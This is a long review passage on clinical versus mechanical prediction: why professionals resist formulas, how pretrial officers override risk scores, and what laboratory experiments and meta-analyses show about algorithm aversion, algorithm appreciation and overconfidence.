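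In *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods*, Vrieze and Grove (2009) approached 491 members of the clinical division of the American Psychological Association, and 183 replied. Of these, 98% said they combined information in their heads and 31% (about 57 people) said they used a formula. The true share of formula users among all 491 could be as low as 12%, if none of the others used one, or as high as 74%, if all of them did. A figure towards the lower end seems more likely, since people interested in formulas were probably readier to answer. The most common reason for not using a formula was that the approach is "conceptually misguided", rather than that tools were missing.

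*Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) reports two surveys of people who make hiring decisions. The first had 93 participants, almost all German, and the second had 230, mostly American. Most participants used expert judgement more often than any other method (87% in the first survey and 82% in the second), usually in a team discussion.

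More recent surveys show psychologists taking up AI quickly. PsyPost's *Survey reveals rapid adoption of AI tools in mental health care* reports that the share of psychologists using AI tools rose from 29% in 2024 to 56% in 2025, although only 1,742 of the 30,000 people invited to the 2025 survey completed it. National Register's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Psychological Practice* (2025) similarly reports that 56.9% of respondents had used AI at work in the previous six months. The most common uses were answering work-related questions (39.5% of users) and producing accessible explanations (35.0%).

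These are not predictions about patients, so the figures can't show that psychologists have become more willing to follow a formula. They are evidence against one explanation Grove and Meehl suggested for resistance, a general dislike of computers that compete with human minds, although letting a chatbot draft a leaflet is different from letting it overrule a psychologist's judgement about a patient.

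### Objections about accuracy

Grove and Meehl listed 17 objections to formulas and replied to each. Some are claims that the formula will predict badly or that the expert will predict better, which can be tested with evidence on accuracy. Others are about how to treat people, what a professional's role should be, or who takes the blame for errors, and these could remain even if the formula were more accurate in every comparison.

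A common objection to formulas is that averages don't apply to the individual patient. Grove and Meehl imagine a doctor who recommends a risky operation. The patient asks how often it works and how many people die, and the doctor replies that the patient is unique and shouldn't worry about statistics. Nobody would find this reassuring. They also imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. It would be foolish to dismiss the odds just because he will play only once.

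A harder problem behind the objection is that every person belongs to many groups with different averages. Meehl used his own chance of dying within a year as an example. He could start with the rate for white men aged 75, but adding his damaged heart valve raises it, and adding his daily five-mile walk lowers it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that still has enough cases for a stable rate. But ten yes-or-no facts create 1,024 groups, so 10,000 patient records spread evenly over them would leave about ten people in each. Grove and Meehl accept that Reichenbach's advice doesn't say exactly where to stop narrowing. Experts have no advantage here, because they also have to choose a comparison group and usually do so from memory.

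Some clinicians go further and argue that each person is unique, so understanding someone requires the details of that person's life, and general laws don't apply. Grove and Meehl reply that every explosion is also unique but still follows the laws of chemistry. Even a biographer relies on generalisations, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. A comparison can settle whether close study of an individual leads to better predictions, and many of the experts who failed to beat a formula had interviewed the person. The objection is strongest when a clinician can point to a particular fact that the formula leaves out, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

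A related complaint is that the formula omits what the expert knows. In the German survey, the most common reason for not always using a formula, given by 35% of those who didn't, was that they couldn't or didn't want to put all their information into numbers. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone can code information that is in a document, for example by counting how often a nurse's notes describe a patient as withdrawn. They concede that this loses some of the flavour of a written case history, but point out that studies have not found that the lost part improves predictions.

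Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, argue that clinicians supply information that no table of frequencies could capture, but that a fixed rule should combine it. In their first study, models built only from clinicians' speculations performed well against statistical regression models. In their second, people's overall predictions were less accurate than those made by mechanically combining their smaller judgements. This approach is well suited to knowledge that an expert can express as a rating before the decision, but less suited to facts that nobody thought to ask about.

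Others say they use both methods. About a fifth of the German participants who didn't always use a formula gave as a reason that combining a formula with their own judgement produces the best decisions. Neumann and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. In "clinical synthesis", the person sees the formula's prediction and then makes the final judgement. In "mechanical synthesis", the formula includes the person's judgement with a fixed weight. Participants who combined a formula with their judgement mostly used clinical synthesis. Experts working this way have often done worse than the formula alone.

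Grove and Meehl are harshest about clinicians who accept the studies but think they are exceptions. If only one or two of 100 clinicians in the studies beat the formula, a clinician needs a record of his own predictions before claiming to be one of them. General confidence is a poor substitute. In *An investigation of self-assessment bias*, 129 mental health professionals rated their own skills above average compared with colleagues who had similar credentials. Only 26% of those invited took part, and better clinicians may have been more likely to reply, but that probably doesn't explain the whole result.

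A last objection in this group is that clinicians want to change what happens, not just predict it. Grove and Meehl answer that choosing a treatment already involves predicting that it will help. They are right, but most risk scores don't predict the effect of treatment. Suppose the Jones family has a 60% risk of a child entering care and the Smith family has a 30% risk, and that a visit from a support worker would reduce the Joneses' risk to 58% and the Smiths' to 10%. The Smiths would benefit ten times as much from the visit, so a social worker can accept the formula's prediction and still send help to them. A formula would have to predict the effect of the visit to guide that decision, and the expert's guess about the effect may be just as poor as her guess about the risk.

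### Objections about values, role and blame

Many people feel that scoring a person is dehumanising. Grove and Meehl reply that how a professional reaches a decision is separate from how they treat someone face to face. A doctor who picks penicillin for a throat infection because it works best on average can still be kind to the patient. In their view, a practitioner who uses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting their own feelings before the other person's good.

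This reply depends on the prediction being for the benefit of the person, as it is in medicine. A parole board predicts a prisoner's behaviour mainly to protect other people. The prisoner can object that he is being kept in prison because of what similar men have done, and a more accurate formula does not remove that objection. Choosing which facts to use also raises a question of fairness. In focus groups that Neumann and colleagues held with Dutch psychologists, someone mentioned that some tools for predicting reoffending use a person's postcode. Researchers can test whether postcodes improve predictions, but not whether it is fair to use them. A parole board that weighs the same facts informally faces the same question, so this is a reason to debate openly which facts to use, not to prefer expert judgement in general.

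Some professionals think using a formula means abandoning their duty. Participants in the mostly American survey said they considered it their professional duty to use their own judgement, and several in the Dutch focus groups thought that deciding when to weigh information differently was the psychologist's job. Grove and Meehl argue that the duty is to make the best decision for the people affected and for whoever is paying. They call it immoral to put the search for understanding ahead of that task. Dana and Thomas see no ethical reason to resist explicit rules for socially important decisions.

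These arguments succeed against a professional who defines duty by results, but are less effective against one who thinks a defendant is owed a decision from a person who has considered the case and can answer for it. Because that view is about who should decide, someone who holds it could admit that the formula makes fewer errors, but would then have to say how many extra errors are acceptable.

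Formulas can also threaten jobs and status. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 social workers who write reports for judges and learn that two of them, with a formula and a supervisor, could do the work equally well. They suggest that senior lawyers would be unhappy to learn that paralegals could predict a court's decisions as accurately as they could, even if the lawyers' jobs were safe. In Neumann's surveys, only 3% of the mostly German group said a formula would reduce their professional status, compared with 23% of the mostly American group. Another 23% of the mostly American group mentioned loss of autonomy. The mostly German group came largely through an online group for people interested in evidence-based hiring, which may be why so few gave this reason.

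The 17 objections do not include the fear of being blamed for a formula's errors, although this could be a rational reason to avoid one. In an invented example, a doctor using their own judgement misses 20 fractures among 1,000 patients, and one in ten of these leads to a complaint. With a rule, the doctor would miss only 10, but three in ten would lead to a complaint because patients are angrier when a doctor has "just followed a rule". The doctor would get two complaints without the rule and three with it, so a doctor who wants to avoid complaints would ignore the rule even though it halves the errors.

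The evidence on how often fear of litigation affects decisions is mixed. It is a frequent explanation for the low use of the ankle rules in the United States. However, none of the participants in the German survey worried that using a formula would be against the law, and 22% of the formula users in the American survey said they used one because it was legally safer. Professionals can cite a recognised rule in their defence. In 1995 Anis and colleagues estimated that the ankle rules would save at least $614,000 per 100,000 patients in Canada and the United States, with litigation costs included. But most of these savings would go to the health system, while the individual doctor would have to deal with the lawsuit. A hospital that wants doctors to use a rule could therefore do more by promising to defend those who follow it than by circulating another study of its accuracy.

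Concern about reputation appears more often in these surveys. About 24% of the German participants who didn't always use a formula said that supervisors, colleagues or others would not accept it. Neumann and colleagues also describe 2016 research by Nolan and others, which found that standardised hiring methods made decision makers worry more about how other people would see them. This increased their fear of losing professional status and made them less willing to use the methods.

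Some evidence suggests that the worry is justified. In a 2011 study by Diab and others, members of the public in the United States and elsewhere considered hiring formulas less useful, less professional and more impersonal than expert judgement. But people with this opinion of formulas may not think less of a particular professional who consults one. The finding also concerns hiring, and a patient might react differently to a doctor who checks a rule before deciding on an X-ray. In the American survey, 18% of formula users even thought that formulas did more for their employer's image.

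### How pretrial officers change scores

Interviews can reveal practices that a questionnaire would miss. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in American pretrial decisions, where a court decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Forty-eight of them were in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same risk assessment. An officer enters facts about the defendant and gets a risk level. A chart then combines that level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation for the judge.

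A Virginia officer can formally override the recommendation but must give the court a written reason. Riley found that officers also influence scores earlier, when they decide how to record the facts. For example, the training defines employment as working at least 20 hours a week or caring for a child or adult. One officer told Riley that he didn't care whether a defendant had tax forms to prove the work, because he thought the question was meant to find out whether the person's time was structured. An officer who insists on tax forms could give the same defendant a worse score.

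Riley counts such choices as overrides, along with the formal ones. Some may be better called interpretations, since the definition of employment doesn't mention tax. Either way, the judge sees only the score. An agency that counted only formal overrides would record that the officer had followed the model, even though he had shaped its output to fit his own judgement.

Some defendants never get a score. Virginia's assessment requires an interview in jail, and pretrial officers suspected that some jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined the interview, to avoid having to arrange it. Riley notes that judges may take a missing score to mean the defendant refused to cooperate. The officers work for a different agency and depend on the jail staff, so their accusation is weaker evidence than an officer's account of his own practice.

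Riley spoke to only one judge, and her evidence on judges and child protection workers comes mainly from earlier research. That evidence includes cases of judges overriding scores at bail hearings and at sentencing. Explanations for why frontline workers in various agencies resist scores include distrust of the output, opposition to monitoring by managers, and reluctance to let their work become less skilled. Some workers also have no guidance for when they disagree with the score. This last problem is the easiest to fix, because the agency can write down when an override is appropriate without persuading anyone that the model is accurate.

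### Stated reasons and actual causes

The reasons professionals give for resisting formulas may be justifications for a choice made on other grounds. A psychologist who fears losing status can tick the same survey box, saying that formulas are conceptually misguided, as one who has thought about the matter and believes it. People may also be unaware of their own motives, in which case even an honest, anonymous answer would be wrong.

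The answers a survey offers also affect which reasons it finds. Neumann and colleagues gave participants a list of reasons drawn from earlier research, with space to add others. Some added that colleagues could veto a decision, or that they had too few applicants to choose from. A survey offering only psychological explanations might have missed these practical ones.

Some respondents may not understand the question. In the mostly American survey, participants read an explanation of the difference between expert judgement and formulas, and 90% of the graduates then said their studies had covered it. Participants next classified three invented hiring decisions, and only 7% of them got all three right. People who can't tell the two methods apart can't reliably report which one they use. Neumann and colleagues doubted the quality of these data and gave more weight to the German survey, in which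 43% classified all three correctly.

More specific questions can reduce these problems. Neal and Grisso (2014) asked forensic clinicians about their two most recent cases, which are easier to report accurately than general habits. Syrowatka (2012) gave Canadian emergency physicians descriptions of ankle injuries and inferred from their decisions how they weighed the signs in the ankle rules against other signs. This method doesn't require physicians to know how they make decisions, although a hypothetical decision carries no risk of a complaint.

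To find out whether a stated reason is a real cause, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether behaviour changes. For example, if professionals avoid formulas because none is available, they should use one when they get it. Grove and Meehl thought poor education was probably the biggest cause of resistance. Vrieze and Grove's results fit this, since how much respondents had discussed formulas in graduate school accounted for much of the pattern in their answers. However, psychologists who were already interested in formulas may have chosen courses that covered them. A 2021 experiment by Neumann and others is better evidence. It found that people who watched a short educational video about the two methods used a formula more and predicted more accurately.

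Overconfidence is especially hard to study by asking people for their reasons, because people who overestimate their accuracy don't know they do. They will say that their judgement is better than the formula, so Sieck and Arkes used experiments to test whether overconfidence was a cause of this resistance.

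## Laboratory experiments on choosing between a model and a person

The two best-known sets of experiments on choosing between a model and a person seem to contradict each other. Participants in one set abandoned a model for a less accurate person, while participants in the other gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

### Seeing a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. In the first of its five studies, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted each applicant's later rank among classmates as a percentile. The rank combined grades, the respect of fellow students,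 the prestige of the first employer and success at work two years after graduation. A statistical model predicted the same ranks from the same facts.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups:

| Group | Practice before the choice |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Human | Made 15 predictions and saw the true results |
| Model | Saw the model's 15 predictions and the true results |
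| Model and human | Made 15 predictions and saw the model's predictions and the true results |

Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten new applicants. The choice applied to all ten, and each prediction within five percentiles of the applicant's actual percentile earned a dollar.

The model was more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 22 percentiles on the paid predictions, compared with their 27. Two of the later studies used an easier task, in which online participants predicted where American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Their errors on this task were nearly twice as large as the model's.

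In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. The test statistics imply that the share choosing the model was roughly 40 percentage points lower in the "model and human" group than among people who had never seen the model, though the gap was about 13 to 16 points in the two airline studies. Most people in the "model and human" groups (83% across the five studies) had seen the model do better than the person, yet they were still less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen it at all. In the smaller airline study, this could have been due to chance.

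Watching a person make larger mistakes than the model did not significantly reduce the share of participants who chose the person. In the admissions study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 in the group that saw only the model perform. Participants' confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they saw their own errors. Those who had watched the model were therefore about equally confident in the model and in themselves, and most participants with equal confidence chose the person.

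Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people had expected far too much. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to place about 17 exactly right themselves. The actual figures were 6 and 2. But unrealistic expectations don't explain the whole effect. Among people who thought the model would make more perfect predictions than they would, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

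The stakes were also low. In the admissions study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's predictions and $1.38 using their own, a difference of about 40 cents. Someone who enjoyed the challenge might have given up that much without believing they would do better than the model.

### Letting people adjust the model

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its predictions. In the first study, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had scored on a maths test, again as percentiles. The researchers told them the model's average error was 17.5 percentiles. When people had to choose between the unaltered model and their own predictions, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose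 it, and when they could replace 10 of its 20 predictions, 73% did.

The size of the adjustment people were allowed to make had little effect on whether they chose the model. In an online study of 816 people, 68% chose the model when they could move its predictions by only two percentiles, compared with 47% when they couldn't change them at all.

These percentages can overstate the increase in reliance, because an adjustable model is a different option from a fixed one. People who choose the fixed model follow it completely, but those who choose the adjustable model move away from it a little. To estimate the overall effect, suppose that everyone who rejected the model made predictions 19 percentiles away from it, which is about the distance in the first study. The last column then gives the average distance for the whole group:

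| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it | Estimated distance from the model, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0 | 10.1 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 | 7.0 |

For the second row, the calculation is 0.71 × 5.0 + 0.29 × 19 = 9.1. Allowing adjustments of 10 percentiles raised the share choosing the model by 24 points but brought the group's predictions only slightly closer to it. In the measured distances, too, people allowed to adjust by 10 percentiles were not significantly closer to the model than people offered the fixed model, but those allowed 5 or 2 were. All three groups with an adjustable model made significantly smaller errors than the fixed-model group.

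Getting more people to choose a model doesn't always improve their predictions, so an agency that measures only how many staff use its model could mistake higher use for success. An earlier draft of the 2016 paper includes an airline study with 1,040 online participants. The model was chosen by 47% of people who couldn't change its predictions and 77% of those who could replace 10 of the 20. The group allowed to make replacements had errors no smaller than the other group's, partly because even those who chose the model made large changes to its predictions.

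The final study in the 2016 paper tested whether the effect persists after feedback. In the first round, 818 people had to use the model either unchanged, with limited adjustments or with unlimited adjustments. They then learned how well they had done and chose a method for a second round. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of the model and were more likely to choose a method that used it again. Limited adjustments also led to better predictions after the feedback than unlimited ones.

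In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were also more willing to use another participant's predictions if they could change them. Wanting control over predictions therefore does not necessarily reflect a dislike of algorithms.

### The same advice with different labels

In these experiments, the model made better predictions than the person. To isolate the effect of the source, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave everyone the same advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The true weight was 164. Some participants read that the figure came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

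The researchers repeated the comparison with predictions of where songs would place in the Billboard chart, and of how much one person would be attracted to another:

| Task | Average weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Average weight on advice from "people" |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

With these weights, someone who first guessed 183 pounds would lower that guess by 9 pounds after advice from the algorithm and by 6 after the same advice from people. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

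People can show algorithm appreciation, giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, and still rely on the algorithm far too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen participant and the algorithm's advice was an average of 314 people's estimates. With no reason to think one person is better than another, the best weight is about 0.5 for a single person's estimate and close to 1 for the average. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24, about 0.26 too low, and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, about 0.66 too low.

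The human advisers in these experiments were ordinary participants, so a preference for an algorithm over strangers might not extend to a choice between an algorithm and an experienced doctor. In a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation about an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. But they may have assumed the doctor was more accurate, which is why Logg and colleagues kept the quality of the advice the same.

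### Why the results differ

One difference is whether the alternative to the model is another person or oneself. To test this, Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task, without any information about the model's past errors. Some chose between the model and another participant, and others between the model and themselves. The table adds the group from the earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues that couldn't change the model:

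| Alternative to the model | What people knew about the model's errors | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | Nothing | 88% |
| Themselves | Nothing | 66% |
| Themselves | Its average error was 4.3 ranks | 47% |

The drop from 88% to 66% is good evidence that people favour their own judgement. Both of Logg's groups were almost equally confident in the model, but people were more confident in their own estimate than in another participant's. Much apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgement.

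The 2015 experiments only partly support the idea that people reject the model out of self-regard. In one study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between the model and a participant from an earlier study. These people chose the model more often than those choosing between the model and themselves, but seeing it perform still made them less likely to choose it. Self-regard can explain the difference between the two groups, but not why people turn away from the model after seeing its errors.

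Another of the 2015 studies bears more directly on overconfidence. All 206 participants saw both their own predictions and the model's. One group earned a dollar for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth, another earned a dollar for each one within 20, and a third earned a bonus based on their average error. People with the easier 20-percentile target were more confident in their own predictions than everyone else (3.20 versus 2.67 on the five-point scale) but no more confident in the model's. They were also less likely to choose the model, though the difference from the 5-percentile group alone was of borderline statistical significance.

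This fits the idea that overconfidence causes people to reject models. However, people reported their confidence after they had chosen, so some may have said it was high to justify choosing themselves over the model. The rule also changed how much money people could expect to earn, not just how confident they felt.

The other difference is whether people know about the model's errors. The drop from 66% to 47% in the table suggests that just stating the average error makes people less likely to choose the model. This is weak evidence, because the two groups came from separate experiments with different payments and numbers of predictions. According to Logg and colleagues, the control group in the original 2015 airline study, which had no information about errors, was about evenly divided between the model and themselves. Two groups in nearly the same situation can therefore differ by about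 as much as the drop in the table. The 2015 experiments are much better evidence that seeing errors matters, because they assigned people to groups at random.

The measure of reliance may also affect the result. Suppose Maria gives a weight of 0.4 to a model's advice and 0.3 to a person's. In an experiment that measures weight on advice, she shows algorithm appreciation. If she has to choose between the model's answer and her own, she may choose her own, because she gives it a weight of 0.6. The researcher may then record algorithm aversion. But this can't be the whole explanation, since 66% of Logg's participants chose the model over themselves in an all-or-nothing choice.

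The two sets of results are compatible, since many participants in both were willing to use a model before they knew about its errors. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, although its main finding concerns people who have seen a model make mistakes. A call worker who has seen a score fail on earlier referrals, and now compares it with her own judgement, is in the situation where these experiments found that people used models least.

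### What the meta-analyses add

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to the individual. If either condition fails, it predicts that they will prefer humans.

The results are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means a preference for AI. The average was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.50 means about 69% of ratings of the human are higher than the average rating of the AI.

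The supplement to the meta-analysis gives separate results for all four combinations. These figures leave out eight outliers, and the last column is the range in which about 80% of similar studies should fall:

| AI seems more capable than people | Decision seems to need tailoring | Average d | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
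| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The averages fit the theory, but three of the four ranges include zero. Even when both conditions hold, a new study could easily find aversion. Logg's attraction experiment is probably an exception in the other direction, because people gave more weight to the algorithm even though predicting whether one particular person will like another would seem to need tailoring.

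The meta-analysis can't fully test the explanation for the conflict between Dietvorst and Logg. Its moderators (features that might change the size of the effect) include the kind of AI, the study design and the country, but not whether people had seen the AI make mistakes or whether the alternative was their own judgement. The theory could explain the effect of errors if seeing a model fail makes it seem less capable. The drop in confidence in the 2015 experiments fits this, but the meta-analysis compares kinds of decision and doesn't track how a person's beliefs change.

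Appreciation was stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, so people's favourable opinions of AI may overstate how much they will use it. It was also stronger when different groups judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both. But people can still prefer an algorithm when they compare it directly with a person. When Logg and colleagues let 52 people choose their adviser for the photograph task, 75% chose the algorithm over another participant.

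Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for software, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. These differences between countries are correlations, and many other features of a country could explain them.

Many of the 163 studies are also far removed from a caseworker's decision, such as those on hotel robots, investment advice and news articles written by software. The newest article in the supplement's list dates from 2022, so the results may not describe what people think of newer AI systems. For child protection, the theory predicts aversion if workers believe that every family needs individual judgement, a view many professionals expressed in surveys.

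A different meta-analysis, *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025), combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments to study how to reduce aversion to algorithms. The average effect was 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm had a larger effect of 0.55, in similar standardised units. The paper suggests telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task in more objective terms.

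Telling a doctor that most colleagues found a tool useful doesn't help her notice when the tool is wrong about a patient, so these interventions could increase overreliance as well as appropriate reliance.

### Learning which adviser to trust

Most of these experiments involve a single choice, but professionals may use the same model for years. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Participants repeatedly chose between lotteries without knowing the odds. They could get advice from people who had already played, or from an algorithm, and had to learn which to trust when the two disagreed.

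The experienced players tended to recommend whichever lottery did better most of the time, even if it was worse on average. For example, suppose lottery A always pays $1, while lottery B pays $2 in nine rounds out of ten and loses $20 in the other. Over ten rounds, A earns $10 and B loses $2, but an adviser who recommends B will look right in nine of them.

The researchers paired this human advice with algorithms that recommended either the lottery with the higher average payoff or the one that did better most of the time. Participants learned to prefer whichever adviser, human or algorithm, favoured the lottery that won more often. This often reversed their initial preference for one source. The pattern depended on how easily participants could tell which adviser was right more often.

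So experience can overcome a preference for humans or for algorithms, but people can also learn from experience to trust the worse adviser. A similar problem could arise with risk scores. Because missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary investigation, an agency may rightly investigate a family with only a 25% risk. In three out of four such cases, the child would have been safe without the investigation, and a worker who counts how often the score seemed right might learn to ignore good advice. The experiments used lotteries, so they don't show whether trained caseworkers would make this mistake.

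The lottery studies' results also differ from those of Dietvorst's 2015 experiments, where most people didn't choose the model even after seeing it do better. In the lottery studies, people chose between two outside advisers and could revise their choice after each round. Dietvorst's participants usually chose between the model and themselves, and they chose only once, after 10 or 15 practice cases. Their choices may reflect a first reaction to the model's errors that would have faded with more experience.

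### Students, online workers and experts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and online workers. The laboratory samples in the 2015 paper had average ages between 21 and 24, and participants only pretended to be admissions officers. They had no professional reputation to protect, and no applicant could complain about a bad prediction. Fear of blame might lead an expert to follow the model more closely or to avoid it, so the size of the effect among students is a poor guide to its size among experts.

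The participants also had no information beyond the facts the model used. A social worker who has spoken to the family may have such information, and so could reject scores as often as students reject the admissions model and still make better decisions than the students.

Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 online workers. Both groups estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events. Everyone received the same advice, labelled as coming from either a person or an algorithm. The online workers relied more on the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, but the professionals relied little on it under either label.

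The researchers measured the accuracy of the three probability forecasts with the Brier score. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the version they used is

Brier score = 2 × (p − y)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 2. These were the events and the scores for the advice:

| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
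|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| A North American or European government imposes sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| Britain begins the formal process of leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The online workers and the professionals were about equally accurate when advice was labelled as human, but the online workers were more accurate when it was labelled as algorithmic. The professionals apparently lost accuracy by ignoring useful advice. This isn't algorithm aversion, because they ignored human advice as well.

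The result depends on only three events, and the advice about sanctions was badly wrong. The sanctions came on 29 December 2016, and the advice would have been nearly perfect if they had come a few days later. The professionals also differed from the online workers in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men and they were older on average. Many of the professionals were not especially experienced forecasters. They averaged 3.7 when asked how often they made forecasts at work, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.3 for the online workers.

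In the 1986 baseball experiment, the more knowledgeable participants also used a helpful rule less. But neither experiment changed the experts' confidence, so neither can show whether overconfidence made them reject advice.

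## Experiments with feedback on people's own calibration

Overconfidence could explain why people neglect good models. People who overestimate their own accuracy when comparing it with a model's will keep answers they should give up. If overconfidence is the cause, lowering their confidence to match their accuracy should make them rely on the model more. Sieck and Arkes tested this hypothesis in three experiments, and also described how it could fail. People might avoid a model because it threatens their self-image or seems dehumanising, and believe in their own accuracy only as a justification. If feedback removed that justification, they would find another, so they would become less overconfident but rely on the model no more than before.

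The earlier evidence was correlational. In the 1986 baseball experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants who knew more about the game used the helpful rule less and did worse, but were more confident in their picks. (Dawes and colleagues put the rule's accuracy at 70%. Sieck and Arkes put it at about 75%, which fits better with the 14 out of 19 answers the rule would have got right.) In 1996 Whitecotton asked professional financial analysts, after a couple of practice trials, how confident they were in forecasting company earnings. The more confident analysts relied less on a decision aid.

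Something else could explain both results. A baseball fan may enjoy picking winners too much to hand the job to a rule, for example.

### The juror task

Participants in Sieck and Arkes's experiments played a new lawyer who has to predict the opinions of prospective jurors. For each juror, they said whether the person would support letting terminally ill patients end their own lives. The jurors were real people who had answered the 1993 General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans. Participants saw five facts about each one:

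- age in years (A)
- political party, from 0 for a strong Democrat to 6 for a strong Republican (P)
- alcohol, 1 for a drinker and 2 for an abstainer (C)
- attendance at religious services, from 0 for never to 8 for several times a week (R)
- opinion of sex before marriage, from 1 for always wrong to 4 for not wrong at all (S)

The researchers fitted an equation to 286 survey respondents and kept another 184 for the experiments. The equation first calculates a score, Y, and then turns it into a probability that the juror says yes:

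Y = 0.31 − 0.02A − 0.26P − 0.37C + 0.21R + 0.63S + 0.30PC − 0.27CR

probability of yes = e^Y / (1 + e^Y)

A 40-year-old political independent (3) who drinks, seldom attends services (2) and sees nothing wrong with sex before marriage has a score of 1.66, which gives her an 84% probability of yes. A 70-year-old strong Republican who doesn't drink, attends services several times a week and thinks sex before marriage is always wrong has a score of −1.80. His probability of yes is 14%, so the equation predicts no, with an 86% chance of being right.

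The equation correctly predicted the answers of 77% of the respondents used to build it and 74% of the new ones. Predicting yes for every new respondent would have been right for 60% of them, and a rule based only on the person's opinion of sex before marriage would have been right for 70%.

Participants gave an answer for each juror and a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was correct. Those with access to the equation could choose to see its prediction by pressing a button. They read that it had been right 77% of the time on the original respondents and might do slightly worse on new people. So they knew roughly how accurate the equation was but lacked an accurate idea of how often they were right themselves.

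### Outcome feedback

The first experiment tested outcome feedback on 114 psychology students. Each student judged 120 practice jurors and then 60 test jurors. Half of the students learned each practice juror's real opinion right after judging that juror, and nobody received feedback during the test.

Earlier research gave some reason to expect feedback to improve calibration. Keren found in 1987 that expert bridge players, who learn the result of every hand, were extremely well calibrated about whether they would make their contracts. But Sieck argued in 2003 that people judge a new case by the first few similar cases they happen to recall. A sample that small gives poor calibration however many cases a person has seen.

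The feedback had no significant effect on students' accuracy, their confidence in each answer or their use of the equation. Students who had received feedback looked at the equation on 30% of test trials, compared with 43% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Students without the equation were right 61% to 62% of the time, barely better than always answering yes. Students with the equation were right 65% of the time and would have done much better by always following it.

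Students' average confidence was about 76%, and they had read that the equation was 77% accurate, so those who trusted their own confidence had little reason to press the button. Yet unaided students were about 12 percentage points less accurate than the equation was on new cases. These numbers fit the hypothesis well, but the experiment couldn't test it because the feedback didn't reduce overconfidence in individual answers.

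After the test, students with access to the equation estimated how often they and the equation had each been right when they disagreed. They were told that one of the two had to be right each time, and the program made the two estimates add up to 100%. Students who had received no feedback estimated that they had been right 61% of the time, and those who had received it estimated 49%. Both groups had actually been right about a quarter of the time.

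So outcome feedback lowered students' opinion of their disagreements as a whole, but not their confidence about individual jurors. Sieck and Arkes suggest that people easily form a convincing story about a single case. Someone who reads that a juror is very religious and never drinks feels sure of the answer, regardless of how often they were right about other jurors. When they look back over 60 cases, they no longer have that story in mind.

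Students who viewed statistics more favourably looked at the equation more often (a correlation of 0.54). This correlation was weaker or not significant in later experiments, but it suggests that people may avoid a model for reasons unrelated to their confidence.

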